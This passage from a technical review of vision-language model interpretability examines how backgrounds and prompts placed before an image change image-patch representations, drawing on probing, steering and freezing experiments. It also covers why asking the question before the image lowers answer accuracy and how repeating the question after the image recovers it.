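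For the scene question, the AUC rose from 0.67 in LLaVA's first layer to a peak of about 0.81 in the middle to late layers, and from 0.63 to about 0.79 in InternVL. For the labels "indoor" and "outdoor", LLaVA's AUC stayed below 0.5 until the last few layers, although the model answered 93.8% of the indoor-outdoor questions correctly. InternVL's AUC for these labels started near 0.5 and reached 0.85 around layers 25 to 28. LLaVA may compute the indoor-outdoor answer at later text positions, or its patches may encode the information in a form that the logit lens doesn't detect.

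The peak values are good evidence that scene information in the patches is related to the answer. The early values are harder to interpret because the logit lens works poorly on image patches in early layers. Outdoor scenes were also easier than indoor ones. If "forest" generally scores higher than "living room" across patches, that alone would raise the AUC. Vilas and colleagues also apparently chose the three patches from the whole picture, so some of the scene information may have been in grey patches around the object.

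### Is InternVL less sensitive to context?

Vilas and colleagues conclude from the two means that InternVL's object patches depend less on the background. Raw cosines cannot support this ranking, because the two models may differ in anisotropy. As a hypothetical example, if patches of unrelated objects had an average cosine of 0.1 in LLaVA and 0.5 in InternVL, subtracting these baselines would leave 0.47 and 0.18, reversing the order.

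The opposite trends across layers could have the same cause. *MLLM-Microscope* (Mussabayev and Mussabayev, 2026) compared two multimodal models built on the same language model, Mistral-7B. The share of the image tokens' variation that lay along a single direction rose and then fell with depth in LLaVA-NeXT, but stayed low throughout OmniFusion. This measures crowding differently from the average cosine, but it shows that the arrangement of image vectors can change differently with depth even when the language model is the same. *Mechanisms of Non-Monotonic Scaling in Vision Transformers* (2025) found high similarity between patches in most layers of three vision encoders, and a different trend with depth after subtracting each image's mean vector.

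LLaVA also divides pictures more finely than InternVL, giving its language model a 24-by-24 grid of image tokens instead of a 16-by-16 grid. Each InternVL token therefore covers more than twice as large a share of the input, and keeping only tokens that lie wholly inside an object excludes a wider band around its edge. If patches near the edge are the most sensitive to the background, this would make InternVL look more stable. The comparison between correct and incorrect answers is safer because it takes place within one model and one layer.

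### Removing the background without painting it grey

A grey background is itself an unusual context. *Do VLMs Answer Without Looking?* (2026) notes that black fill also gives the model a signal, and instead blocks attention to the tokens being removed. Some of the shift in the representation that Vilas and colleagues measured may be a response to a large uniform area rather than to the loss of the kitchen. Comparing several fill colours, or replacing one kitchen with another, would help separate the two effects.

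Takishita, Gala and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Can Compensate for Deficiencies in Visual Representations*, blocked attention between part of an animal or person, such as a cat's ear, and the rest of the picture, without changing the pixels. They then used the logit lens to measure how highly the word "ear" ranked at the ear's patches. In LLaVA-1.5-13B, blocking attention only in the language model made little difference. Blocking it in both the encoder and the language model made most parts much harder to identify, although a person's leg was still fairly easy. Context had therefore added information about which body part the patches showed. But much of this context was the rest of the animal or person, so we can't tell from this result how much the surroundings contributed.

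When they blocked attention only in the encoder, the language model largely made up for it. It recovered almost everything when they blocked attention in just the last six of the encoder's 24 layers, but far less when they blocked it in the last 18. The language model can evidently supply much of the missing context itself, even though each patch there can draw only on earlier patches. A patch may therefore gain information about its surroundings only after it enters the language model, which is a reason to measure contextual modulation at several depths.

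Cropping also avoids grey fill. In *Object Context Leaves a Halo*, Kumar and Jain (2026) encoded 900 photographs with four versions of DINOv2, then encoded crops cut along patch boundaries so that every remaining patch kept the same pixels. They measured how much the representation of each background patch changed. In the smallest encoder, it changed up to 36% more for patches 4–16 pixels from an object than for patches at least 64 pixels away, which suggests that objects affect nearby patches more than distant ones.

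Most of this effect depended on position. Objects and the background next to them tend to be near the centre of a photograph. When Kumar and Jain compared near and distant background at the same image positions, the difference disappeared in both standard encoders. Differences of 8% and 20% remained in two versions with *registers*, extra tokens that represent no patch and give the network somewhere to store information about the whole image. These differences faded towards the encoder's output, and some of the nearest patches may have contained a few pixels of the object. Vilas and colleagues did not control for position, which could also have affected their comparison.

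### Information about an object outside its own patches

Stability covers only the object's own patches, but information about the object can also be elsewhere. In *The Dual Mechanisms of Spatial Variable Binding in Vision–Language Models*, Cui, Prakash and colleagues (2026) gave Qwen2-VL-7B pictures of three coloured squares in a row and asked for the colour of the square to the left or right of the middle one. Suppose one picture has red on the left and blue on the right, and a second has the two swapped. The researchers replaced the vectors of the red and blue squares in the first picture with those of the same-coloured squares in the second. Each position kept its colour, but its new vectors came from a square on the opposite side.

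When Cui and colleagues replaced only the patches of the squares, the model's answer did not reliably change. When they replaced the whole vertical strip around each square, including the background, the answer switched from red to blue. Swapping the strips had this effect on the encoder's output and in the language model up to about layer 24. The strips were four tokens wide on a 12-by-12 grid, so this swap replaced two-thirds of the picture, but general disruption probably doesn't explain the switch, because the answer changed to the one colour expected from the swap. The same contrast appeared in four other models, though in Pixtral-12B the strips had an effect only in layers 8 to 17 of the language model, which seems to compute the order itself.

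Some of the information in the strips is their own location. A probe trained to tell left, middle and right squares apart gave similar answers for the background above and below each square. In Gemma 3 4B, it did so before the first attention layer, when a background patch cannot yet contain information about a square. The probe was detecting the position information that the encoder adds to each patch.

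To separate coordinates from context, Cui and colleagues also shifted the row so that the same place held the rightmost square in one layout and the leftmost in another. In Gemma's first encoder layer, a probe trained on both layouts was 81% accurate. Coordinates alone would allow about 83%, since they identify two of the three squares but leave the probe to guess between two answers for the one in the shared place. By layer 10, accuracy exceeded 99% in both Gemma and Qwen2-VL-7B. Both models therefore represented a square in the same place differently depending on which side its neighbours were on, which is contextual modulation of a named property.

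An object's identity seems to be stored more locally than its position. In *Mechanisms of Object Localization in Vision–Language Models*, Schaumlöffel, Vilas and Roig (2026) asked models to list the objects in a photograph, and replaced some of the image tokens with an average vector before they entered the language model. They used only photographs in which the models failed to name the object once it had been digitally erased, so that guesses from the background could not inflate the scores.

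| Tokens replaced in LLaVA-1.5-13B | Share of image | Object named |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 65.3% |
| Random tokens | 8% | 63.9% |
| Every token touching the object | 8% | 31.4% |
| The same, plus a ring one token wide | 14% | 15.1% |

The object's own tokens matter most. But replacing the ring of neighbouring patches, which contained none of the object's pixels, halved the remaining accuracy. This suggests that the encoder had copied some information about the object into those patches. Alternatively, the block of average vectors may have revealed the object's outline, which replacing the ring then blurred.

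Tartaglini, Grant and colleagues (2025), in *Diagnosing Bottlenecks in Data Visualization Understanding by Vision-Language Models*, followed this spread through the encoders of three models. In pairs of scatter plots, they replaced the vectors of one plot's data points with those from the other plot. At the start of the encoder, this always changed the answer to the one for the other plot, because the plots differed only in their points. In deeper layers, this swap generally worked less often, while the remaining patches kept or gained influence. Swapping all the patches worked better than swapping only the data-point patches or only the rest.

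If we drew reeds around the duck-rabbit and measured only the bill, we could therefore miss part of the effect. A fuller measurement would include the patches around the head and report them separately, since the reeds would change the pixels in some of those patches.

### Objects in scenes that do not fit

An object in an unlikely place is a useful test because the object and its surroundings suggest different things. *ORIC* (2025) found that such conflicts impaired recognition in 18 models. In one example, GPT-5 failed to recognise a train in an office. But errors like this do not show whether the representation of the train's patches changed or the read-out was biased towards objects that belong in offices.

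In *Common Objects Out of Context (COOCo)*, Merlo, Takmaz and colleagues (2025) examined the internal workings of one model. They used an image generator to replace objects in photographs with others that fitted the scene to different degrees, such as a large ham instead of a laptop on an office desk. Across six models, naming accuracy was about 0.8 for the original objects and for new ones of the same kind, 0.5 for different objects that fitted well, and 0.4 for those that fitted moderately or poorly. Most of the drop therefore came from changing the kind of object, and only a little from poor fit. Covering the background with visual noise steadily improved the naming of objects that fitted poorly, which is better evidence that the scene has an effect.

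In LLaVA-OneVision-0.5B, Merlo and colleagues measured how much attention the model paid to the object when naming it. Attention was strongest in the middle layers. It was higher for correct answers than for incorrect ones, and higher for objects that fit the scene poorly than for those that fit it well. The pattern also appeared in real photographs of objects physically placed in the wrong rooms, so the image generator did not cause it.

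This attention comes from the text position that produces the name, so it is part of the read-out. The model could attend more to the ham in an office even if the ham's patches had the same hidden states as in a kitchen. To test whether they differ, we would have to paste the same ham into pictures of both rooms, at the same position and size, and compare the hidden states of its patches.

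## How a task stated before the image changes the patches

Text placed before an image may describe the scene, name an object or set a task. Researchers can test whether this text improves the patch vectors by examining the vectors directly rather than the model's answers.

### True and false descriptions

Liu and colleagues ran such a test on LLaVA-OneVision 7B, using the image's *value* vectors, which later positions collect when they attend to a patch. The model stores four sets of these vectors in each of its 28 layers, and for each task the researchers reported the result from the best of the 112 sets.

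The task in RefCOCO is to find the object that a phrase describes. Liu and colleagues converted the phrase into the same kind of vector as the patches, selected the patches whose vectors had the highest dot products with it, and compared that region with the object's true outline. The task in SPair71K is to match points on two objects of the same class, such as the left ears of two cats, for which they chose the patch with the nearest vector. The task in BDD-10K is to find the parts of a driving scene, such as the road. They then repeated each task with relevant text before the image. The text was a caption for RefCOCO, the object's class name for SPair71K, and a sentence giving the time of day and type of road for BDD-10K.

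| Text before the image | RefCOCO | SPair71K | City street by day (BDD-10K) | Highway at night (BDD-10K) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 64.8 | 46.1 | 69.7 | 63.4 |
| Relevant | 65.3 | 46.5 | 70.4 | 68.2 |
| Random | 64.4 | 45.8 | 68.9 | 63.2 |
| Wrong | – | 44.9 | 68.5 | 62.1 |

The random text, a sentence about croissants and tea, lowered all four scores slightly, so putting any text before the image seems to hurt performance a little. Relevant text scored higher than random text by 0.9 points on RefCOCO, 0.7 on SPair71K, 1.5 on the daytime streets and 5.0 on the night highways. The first two gains are barely larger than the drops caused by random text, so most of the evidence that relevant text helps comes from the night scenes.

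Wrong prefixes match a helpful prefix more closely than random text does, because random text differs in subject and style as well as in truth. For the driving scenes, Liu and colleagues kept the sentence from the relevant prefix and changed only the time and place, so that a night-time highway became a daytime street. Scores with wrong prefixes were lower than with random text on every task where they tried both. On the night scenes, scores with the true and false sentences differed by 6.1 points, and only the content of the sentence can explain the difference.

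To produce these gains, the prefix must have changed some patches differently from others. On RefCOCO, for example, adding the same vector to every patch would change every dot product by the same amount, so the same patches would still rank highest. But these prefixes contain only facts about the picture, not a task for the model to do.

### A mark on the object in question

Song, Lepori and Pavlick kept the picture fixed and varied the task. Each picture contained three coloured shapes, aligned with the patch grid so that each filled a four-by-four block of patches. They asked Qwen2.5-VL-7B and InternVL3-8B how many red shapes there were, whether there was a red shape, or which shape was to the left of the blue square.

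Their probe could pick out the object in question after prompts like these, but not after the control prompts, such as a caption of all three objects. Song and colleagues call the property the probe detects a *reference* representation, because it marks the object the text refers to.

The control prompts rule out the possibility that the probe succeeded because of a bias in the pictures. If the objects asked about had tended to have a particular colour or position, for example, the probe could have succeeded even when the prompt contained no question. The controls are less useful for separating the effect of asking about an object from that of merely mentioning it, because the caption mentions all three objects and does not single one out. A closer comparison would be a statement that mentions only one object, such as "There is a red square."

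The spatial questions partly make up for this. "What shape is left of the blue square?" names only the blue square, but the probe detects the reference signal at the object to its left. The model must have used the objects' positions to select that object. If it had only matched the words of the question to the colours and shapes in the picture, the signal would have appeared at the blue square.

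To test whether the mark affects the answer, Song and colleagues steered the model with the average difference in an object's patch representations between questions about that object and questions that were not about it. The two questions in each pair used the same template, and the object looked the same in both runs, so its appearance largely cancels out. For the counting and yes/no questions, some pairs changed the colour or shape named in the question from one in the picture to one absent from it, such as from "red" to "green". Others compared "red" with "not red", so both prompts contained the word "red". The spatial pairs reversed the relation, for example from "left of" to "right of".

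The researchers added these vectors to image patches at various strengths and checked whether the answer changed as it would if the question were about a different object. Spatial questions are a stricter test than counting or yes/no questions, because damaging an object's patches can be enough to lower a count or turn a "yes" into a "no". In photographs, they counted a success only if the model named the new object instead of giving its original answer, which damage alone would rarely cause.

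Vectors from one task generally worked on the others, except that vectors from spatial questions did not transfer to counting. The vectors also worked on photographs, although the researchers had computed them only from coloured shapes. In the photographs, vectors from the same task changed the answer most often. Vectors from other tasks did so less often, but still far more often than random vectors. This transfer is the best evidence that the vectors contain something besides the prompts' wording, since the wording of "How many red shapes" should not help the model find the object to the left of a dog.

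Success was lower on counting, and Song and colleagues accept that the reference signal may not be the only mechanism. InternVL3's vectors for counting and yes/no questions performed poorly when they included the "not red" pairs, so the researchers used only the pairs with an absent colour or shape for those tasks. The two prompts in these pairs contain different colour or shape words, so the vectors may include more information from the text.

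### Strengthening the property that matters

The reference signal marks an object as relevant. Song and colleagues tested whether the task also changes how the model represents the object's colour or shape. They used concept directions, following *The Geometry of Representational Failures in Vision Language Models* (Savietto, Campbell and colleagues, 2026), which had compared the directions for 36 combinations of colour and shape in three models. The directions for two combinations were more similar if the combinations shared a colour or a shape, and it mattered little which colour or shape they shared. This suggests that the models represent the two properties largely independently, so it makes sense to measure them separately.

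For an object o, an attribute a and a prompt p, the strength of the attribute after layer ℓ is the average projection over the object's sixteen patches:

Proj_ℓ(o, a, p) = 1/16 · Σ_i h_ℓ,i(o, p) · V_ℓ,i(a)

Here h_ℓ,i is the hidden state of the object's i-th patch, and V_ℓ,i(a) is the direction for attribute a at that patch's position within the object. Song and colleagues compared this value across prompts in three experiments, averaging over 5,000 images in each.

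The simplest experiment compared "Focus on the shape of each object in the image" with the same instruction about colour. The baseline was a caption that listed the colour and shape of every object. The instruction about shape raised an object's projection on its own shape above the baseline and had little effect on its colour, while the instruction about colour did the reverse. A trace of words such as "red" and "square" in the patches would not explain these increases, because the caption contained those words and neither instruction did. In a direct comparison of the two instructions, the effect on shape was notably larger than the effect on colour.

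In another experiment, Song and colleagues showed the model two large overlapping objects and asked it to describe only the one in front or only the one behind. Each prompt raised the projections on the chosen object's colour and shape. Because each object covered almost the whole picture, they averaged over all the patches, so the result does not show whether the change happened in the chosen object's patches or elsewhere.

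The experiment with spatial questions does locate the change. It compared "What objects are left of the blue square?" with the same question using "right" instead of "left". Suppose there is a red circle on the left and a green star on the right. In the late layers, the circle's patches projected more strongly on "red" and "circle" when the question was about the left, even though neither question contains those words. This is stronger evidence than finding the question's own words in the patches. For instance, when Abhinandan and colleagues asked Qwen3-VL whether an adult was chasing a child, some patches decoded to "adult", "chase" and "child", which could have come from the question itself.

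The strengthening began several layers after the reference signal first became readable. Song and colleagues suggest that the middle layers find the relevant object and the later ones sharpen its attributes. The order fits this account but does not show that the reference signal causes the sharpening. To test that, one could add the reference vector to a different object in the middle layers and check whether that object's colour and shape are represented more strongly in later layers.

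### What the absent concepts can rule out

In each experiment, Song and colleagues also measured projections on colours and shapes that were not in the picture. These projections changed little in the experiments with front and back objects and with spatial questions, so the prompts had not pushed the patches towards every colour and shape. The instruction about shape, compared with the one about colour, raised projections on the true shape and lowered those on absent shapes. The researchers interpret the drop as active suppression of the alternatives.

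Part of this fall follows from how the directions are defined. Each one starts as the difference between the average for one shape and the average for all shapes. If the six shapes are equally common, these differences add up to zero:

Σ_a (μ_a − μ_all) = 0

A hidden state's projections on the six differences must then also add up to zero. If the differences are about equally long and a square's projection on "square" rises by 1.0, its projections on the other five shapes must fall by 0.2 on average. Strengthening the true shape would therefore lower the projections on the absent shapes even if the model had no separate process for suppressing them.

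The two spatial questions raise a similar problem, because comparing them cannot show whether asking about an object raises its values or asking about the other object lowers them. Each object is the subject of one question, and the researchers chose arbitrarily which question to treat as the main one. If the question about the left raises the values for the object on the left, relative to the question about the right, the object on the right must show the opposite change on average. Song and colleagues conclude that the later layers suppress competing alternatives while sharpening the object in question, but separating these effects requires a neutral prompt, like the caption in the experiment with shape and colour.

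The vectors for an object's patches might also have grown longer without changing direction. This would raise their projections on the object's own colour and shape and lower those on absent colours and shapes, which resembles the pattern in the spatial experiment. Greater length cannot explain the effect of the instructions about shape and colour, because those instructions raised one property relative to the other. Repeating the spatial measurement with cosines, which ignore length, would show whether length alone explains the pattern.

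### Shape still dominates under a question about colour

In Song and colleagues' similarity tables for 36 single objects, which describe the representation as a whole, switching from the question about shape to the one about colour improved the fit for colour and weakened the fit for shape, but shape remained the better fit under both questions. Even when the model only has to report a colour, its representation of a red square is therefore still closer to those of other squares than to those of other red things.

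In layers 16, 19 and 22, the question about shape made objects of different shapes less similar, while pairs with the same shape stayed about as similar or became slightly more so. The question about colour had a subtler effect, making objects of the same colour more similar by layers 25 and 28.

Layer 28 is the last layer of Qwen2.5-VL-7B, so no later layer can use a change that first appears there. *ShortV* (2025), which studies how to save computation by skipping updates to image tokens, also notes that the last layer's updates to these tokens cannot affect the model's output. Any influence that the grouping by colour has on the answer must therefore come from earlier layers.

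### Does the strengthening affect the answer?

Song and colleagues tested this with the freezing experiment described earlier. For a question about the red circle, with a green star on the other side, they measured the model's preference as

Gap = score("red") − score("green")

where the scores are the model's outputs before it converts them into probabilities. Freezing the red circle's patches reduced the gap at every starting layer, including the final ones, where the strengthening was most pronounced. Freezing from an earlier layer reduced it more. The results for shape were similar.

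The later updates to those patches therefore contribute to the model's confidence. But freezing also stops every other update at that position, such as the growth of the reference signal, which could equally explain the drop in confidence. The drop also need not change the answer. In an invented example where the gap fell from 8 to 6, the model would still assign "red" about 400 times the probability of "green".

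This helps reconcile the result with studies that freeze image tokens to save computation. *Attend, Transform, or Silence* (2026) kept all the image tokens of two multimodal models fixed after layer 24 and found only a marginal loss on four benchmarks, although the late updates were often large. If those prompts put the question after the image, as is usual, the patches could not have contained information about the task, so freezing them would not have removed the kind of strengthening that Song and colleagues measured.

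The order of the prompt may also matter because some answers rely on image information held in the text tokens. Salazar, Frank and colleagues (2026), in *Pathways of Visual Information Flow in Vision-Language Models*, traced how visual information reaches the answer in prompts where the text can draw on the image. They gave Qwen3-VL-4B the same question about two different pictures and, at every layer, replaced the text tokens of one run with those of the other, so the answer showed whether the model took its information from the text tokens or from the patches. For questions about spatial relations, it followed the text tokens in 98% of cases with synthetic pictures and 91% with photographs. When the model had to name an object, it followed the patches in 100% of cases with synthetic pictures and 97% with photographs.

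In the spatial task, visual information had reached the text tokens by the middle layers, and replacing the patches in later layers no longer affected the answer. When the question comes before the image, no visual information can reach its tokens, so the answer position has to get it from the patches themselves or from text after the image. Late changes to the patches could therefore matter more for Song and colleagues' spatial questions than if the same questions came after the image.

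Salazar and colleagues also found that when they blocked the direct route from the patches to the answer, the model switched to the route through the text and still performed the task. Any experiment that disables part of a model may therefore show what the model can do under unusual conditions instead of what it normally does. In a freezing experiment, such rerouting would make the late updates look less important than they are.

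### Adding one property at a time

Song and colleagues also tested the property directly by adding the concept directions to the patches of one object, at strengths from −120 to 120, and measuring how much the gap changed. Adding "red" to the red circle's patches widened the gap, and subtracting it narrowed the gap. The same edit changed the gap much less when applied to the rival object's patches. This difference was clearest in the late layers.

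Unlike freezing, this experiment changes a single direction, so the other updates continue. Also unlike freezing, it shows that the model's answer is more sensitive to the colour or shape at one object than at the other. A general shift towards "red" anywhere in the picture would not have the same effect.

There is good independent evidence that such directions affect what a model reports. Savietto and colleagues replaced one colour with another in the patches of 60 photographs, using

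h′ = h − (h · v_A)v_A + (h · v_A)v_B

where v_A is the direction for the true colour and v_B the one for the new colour. This removes the part of the vector that points towards the old colour and adds the same amount of the new one. Qwen2.5-VL-7B then reported the new colour in 84.7% of cases, InternVL2.5-8B in 88.4% and Gemma 3 12B in 95.7%. Directions from a trained probe worked in only 3.7% of cases for Qwen and Gemma, which supports Song and colleagues' decision to use differences between averages. These edits applied to the patch vectors that the vision encoder passes to the language model, however, so they do not test the late-layer directions in which Song and colleagues measured the effect of the task.

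Adding vectors does not show whether the strengthening that the task itself produces is large enough to matter. The model could be sensitive to the relevant object's colour simply because the answer position takes information from that object's patches, even if the task had not strengthened the colour at all. A more direct test would measure how much the question raises the patches' projection on "red" compared with a neutral prompt, then subtract that amount and change nothing else. The resulting fall in the gap would show how much the strengthening contributes. Subtracting an equal amount in a random direction would show how much of that fall comes merely from disturbing the patches.

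### How far the findings extend

Song and colleagues used only pictures of simple coloured shapes to measure whether a task strengthens the representation of attributes. Their experiments with photographs tested the reference vectors, so they show that the mark on the relevant object generalises, but not that a task strengthens the representation of a real flower's colour or a real animal's shape. They also studied only colour and shape, in two models of similar size.

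In all these pictures, the relevant attribute is plainly visible regardless of the question. The task makes that attribute, such as the colour of a red circle, more prominent in the patches. With an ambiguous drawing, the task would instead have to favour one of two possible readings. However, a stronger representation of the relevant attribute does not guarantee a better answer. Abhinandan and colleagues found that both Qwen2.5-VL-7B and InternVL3-8B answer less accurately when the question comes before the image.

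## When patches change but answers do not improve

Putting the question before the image can make answers worse, even if it marks the relevant object and strengthens its colour or shape. Abhinandan and colleagues reported this in July 2026. They gave five open models the same system prompt, image and question, and changed only the question's position. Four of the five did worse when the question came first, a result they call the question-first paradox.

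### How much accuracy falls

Their main benchmark, NaturalBench, has 1,900 groups, each with two pictures and two questions. Group accuracy is the share of groups in which the model answers both questions correctly for both pictures. Winoground uses the same kind of score, while POPE scores each yes/no question separately.

| Model | NaturalBench, question first | NaturalBench, question last | POPE, gain from question last | Winoground, gain from question last |
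|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 27.0% | 35.1% | 2.1 points | 9.5 points |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 10.2% | 27.7% | 5.7 | 18.5 |
| InternVL3-8B | 27.6% | 35.5% | 5.3 | 21.0 |
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 0.0% | 12.3% | 37.1 | 4.8 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 23.2% | 22.6% | 0.5 | −0.5 |

Group accuracy magnifies the effect because one wrong answer makes the whole group count as wrong. When each picture-question pair is scored separately, Qwen3-VL-8B's accuracy is 75.3% with the question first and 79.2% with it last. LLaVA-1.5 is an extreme case, answering "Yes" to everything when the question came first.

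None of Gemma's differences is statistically significant. Gemma is the largest of the five models and the only one whose patches can attend to each other in both directions within the language model, so the comparison can't show whether size or bidirectional attention explains this result, if either does.

Other tests also suggest that the gap is not universal. In a small test in *Beyond Correct Answers* (2026), a Qwen3 model scored 88.0% with the question first and 88.5% with it last, while GPT-4.1-mini did slightly better with the question first. But sensitivity to order in general extends beyond small open models. In *Same Evidence, Different Answer*, Paruchuri, Koyejo and Adeli (2026) tested 18 models, including some frontier systems, on prompts shuffled in five ways, one of which changed the order of text and images. Every model was sensitive to order, and even the best changed its answer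 in 13.4% of trials.

### Is the shift in the patches large?

Abhinandan and colleagues compared image patch representations at layer 18 of Qwen3-VL-8B with those produced from the image alone. The average cosine similarity was 0.91 when the question came after the image, below 1 because of the system prompt, and 0.86 when the question came first. In the most affected patches, it fell to 0.62.

The paper has no control that replaces the question with irrelevant text of the same length, so we can't attribute the drop in average cosine from 0.91 to 0.86 to what the question asks. The rest of the text, about 37 tokens, lowered the cosine by 0.09, and the question, about 28 tokens, lowered it by a further 0.05. We would expect roughly this if any text shifted the patches in proportion to its length, although the first text before an image may have an unusually large effect.

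The two averages also don't determine how far apart the patch representations are under the two orders. If one vector has a cosine of 0.91 with the baseline and another has a cosine of 0.86, their cosine with each other could be anywhere from 0.57 to 0.99.

The living-room photograph is the closest substitute for a control because its two questions are both short and similar in form. When the question came first, the cosine similarity between the patches under the two questions fell with depth, to 0.825 at the last layer. So the content of the question changes the patches, at least in this photograph. But no layer comes after the last one to use the difference there, and the change was not concentrated on the television or the cat. The distance each patch moved under one question had a correlation of 0.98 with the distance it moved under the other.

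A separate test inserted up to 120 neutral padding tokens after the question. It measured only accuracy, which stayed at about 27%. Song and colleagues still provide the better evidence that a question puts task information into the patches. They compared questions with captions, though in other models.

### What the answer position reads

Abhinandan and colleagues argue that the patch representations are sound and that the model fails when using them to produce an answer. They selected 150 yes/no questions that Qwen3-VL-8B answered correctly when the question came last and wrongly when it came first. Attention from the answer position to the question peaked at 0.148 with the question last and 0.068 with it first. Attention to the image peaked at 0.094 with the question last and 0.237 with it first.

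They also used the logit lens to follow the answer from layer to layer. With the question first, the model settled early on a wrong answer in 41% of the selected pairs, compared with 2% with the question last. The selection exaggerates this contrast because it includes only pairs where the question-first run ends in a wrong answer and the question-last run in a right one. Early wrong answers would therefore be more common in the question-first runs whatever the cause. Most of the question-first failures also did not involve settling early on a wrong answer.

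The attention knockout experiment avoided this problem because it used 250 yes/no pairs chosen without regard to the outcome. The table shows how accuracy changed, in percentage points, when the researchers cut the answer position's direct connection to one part of the prompt.

| Connection cut | Question first | Question last |
|---|---|---|
| To the question | +0.4 | −5.6 |
| To the image | −9.6 | 0.0 |
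| To a random stretch of text of equal length | +0.4 | −0.8 |

Only the losses of 5.6 and 9.6 points are statistically distinguishable from zero. When the question comes last, the answer position relies on its direct connection to the question and does not need one to the image, presumably because the question's tokens already contain the relevant information from the patches. The reverse holds when the question comes first: the answer position relies on its direct connection to the image and does not need one to the question.

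This shows that the model uses the two prompts differently, but it does less to explain the loss of accuracy. Before any cut, the model scored 57.6% on these pairs with the question first and 58.8% with it last, a difference of only three pairs. Guessing would give about 50%.

The earlier paper *Words or Vision* (2025) reports that placing text before the image made the model Phi3.5 favour the answer suggested by the text more often. This complicates the view that the answer relies too much on the image. The two results may be compatible, since a text that suggests an answer can influence the output in ways that a question does not.

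### Asking the question twice

As a remedy, Abhinandan and colleagues propose *question echoing*, which states the question both before and after the image. They cite a similar finding in educational psychology, where asking a question both before and after a passage helped readers more than asking it in only one place. Echoing is also a useful experiment because the second copy cannot affect the patch representations. They are exactly the same as in the question-first prompt, so any improvement over that prompt must come from later positions.

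The table compares four prompts for Qwen3-VL-8B, with the average cosine between the patches and those of the image alone.

| Order of the prompt | Average cosine | NaturalBench | Winoground |
|---|---|---|---|
| Image, system prompt, question | 1.00 | 33.9% | 28.0% |
| System prompt, image, question | 0.91 | 35.1% | 31.8% |
| System prompt, question, image | 0.86 | 27.0% | 22.3% |
| System prompt, question, image, question | 0.86 | 35.0% | 37.5% |

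Accuracy does not track the cosine similarity between patch representations. Moving the system prompt in front of the image changes the representations and slightly improves the answers. The last two prompts produce identical patch representations, but their scores differ by 8.0 points on NaturalBench and 15.2 on Winoground. When a short cue replaced the second copy of the question, after the image, NaturalBench accuracy rose only to 29.2%, so the content of that copy matters.

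When the question already followed the image, adding a copy before the image made no difference for Qwen3-VL-8B on NaturalBench but raised its Winoground accuracy by 5.7 points. The gain may come from the changed patches, but it could also come from the second copy of the question attending to the first.

The researchers describe an early question's effect on the patches as benign, but the results for Qwen2.5-VL-7B give reason to doubt this. Adding an early question to its question-last prompt lowered NaturalBench accuracy from 27.7% to 19.1%. A copy of the question was still near the answer position, so poor access to the question cannot easily explain the drop. The early question may have made the patches less useful, or the model may handle the unfamiliar format poorly.

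In Qwen3-VL-8B, the order question, image, question, image scored 35.4%, as high as the ordinary question-last prompt, even though a whole image separates the last question from the answer. Two copies of the image after a single question scored only 28.1%. Distance from the question therefore does not fully explain the results in this model either. The score seems to depend on whether some copy of the question comes after some copy of the image, so that the question's tokens can collect visual information.

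The prompt ordered image, question, image, question scored highest, at 37.4%. It contains the same material as the prompt that scored 35.4%, and the researchers attribute the difference to training, in which images usually come first. Repeating the image nearly quadruples the attention computation needed to process the prompt, while repeating the question adds about 2%.

### A double dissociation

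Contextual modulation by the question and an answer suited to the question are doubly dissociated, meaning each can occur without the other. When the question comes last, a model can report football for one question and a sleeping cat for the other from exactly the same patch representations. When the question comes first, the patch representations change with the question, but the answers get worse.

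Guo, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Read Together, Answer Apart*, provide much more evidence for the image-first half. They placed up to 16 questions about an image after it and compared each answer with the answer to the same question asked alone. The patches were the same in both cases. Even so, when the questions were asked together, each of 22 models corrected 15% to 30% of the answers it had gotten wrong alone and gave wrong answers to 5% to 31% of the questions it had gotten right.

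Their controls matched the length of the preceding text. From the second question on, models corrected 22.3% of their errors after questions about the same picture, 15.7% after questions without a picture, and 13.7% after questions about a different picture. In 14 models, the researchers also blocked attention from the earlier questions to the image but kept the questions' text. Accuracy fell in all 14, by 1.8 points on average. The text tokens of the earlier questions therefore contained visual information that helped with later questions, although the patches had not changed.

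The effect of later questions on the answer is especially easy to isolate for the first question in the list, because they cannot change the patches or the hidden states of that question's tokens. They can affect only the step that produces the answer. Hiding them during that step reduced the number of correct answers that became wrong from 127 to 61, out of 1,384 cases.

The question-first half is less conclusive. It shows that modulation does not guarantee a better answer, but the changed patches might still help a little while something else does more harm. Either way, the amount of modulation alone does not predict accuracy.

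### Why changed patches can still matter

This seems to conflict with the steering and freezing experiments of Song and colleagues, in which interventions on the patches affected the model's output. The knockout experiment suggests how both results can be true. When the question came first, the researchers could cut the answer position's direct connection to it without any loss, so any information the answer position uses about the task must reach it indirectly. The patches may provide that information along with information about the picture, since they have already drawn on the question and the answer position depends on its connection to them.

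Patches may carry information well for some tasks and poorly for others. With the question first, Qwen2.5-VL-7B correctly answered 94% of Song and colleagues' counting questions about coloured shapes, 89% of the yes/no questions and 99% of the spatial ones. On NaturalBench, the same model's group accuracy was only 10.2%, or 64.9% when each picture-question pair was scored separately. The reference signal could be enough to identify the object to the left of a blue square, but a mark on one object would not express whether an adult is chasing a child, because that depends on a relation between two people. This explanation is a conjecture, since the two sets of pictures also differ greatly in difficulty.

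Tokens that the chat format adds after the image could also carry information about the question. Blocking only the patches' attention to the question would show whether the patches carry the task information, but neither paper reports this experiment.

### Repairing the middle layers

Gupta and Gandelsman (2026), in *Test-Time Training for Modality Order Consistency in Vision-Language Models*, independently found the same failure, also in July. Across three models and three multiple-choice benchmarks, putting the question first lowered accuracy by 6 to 26 points. The largest drop was on MMStar, where InternVL2-8B fell from 61.6% to 35.5%. Without the image, it scored 29.2%, and random guessing would give 25%.

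To locate the failure, they ran each example in both orders and replaced the last token's hidden state in the question-first run with the one from the image-first run. For examples that only the image-first prompt got right, replacing it before layer 17 rarely corrected the answer. The success rate rose sharply around layers 18 to 20 and then levelled off. They conclude that the failure arises in a narrow band of middle layers.

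The experiment shows only when the last position normally acquires the answer. It does not rule out an earlier problem in the patches. By layer 20 of the image-first run, the last token's state probably already contains the answer, so inserting it would correct the question-first run no matter where that run had gone wrong. Testing for a problem in the patches would require replacing the patch states instead.

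They also reduced the failure with *test-time training*, which adjusts the model's weights separately for each example. The model answers in both orders, and a few training steps then reduce

D_KL(p_image-first ‖ p_question-first)

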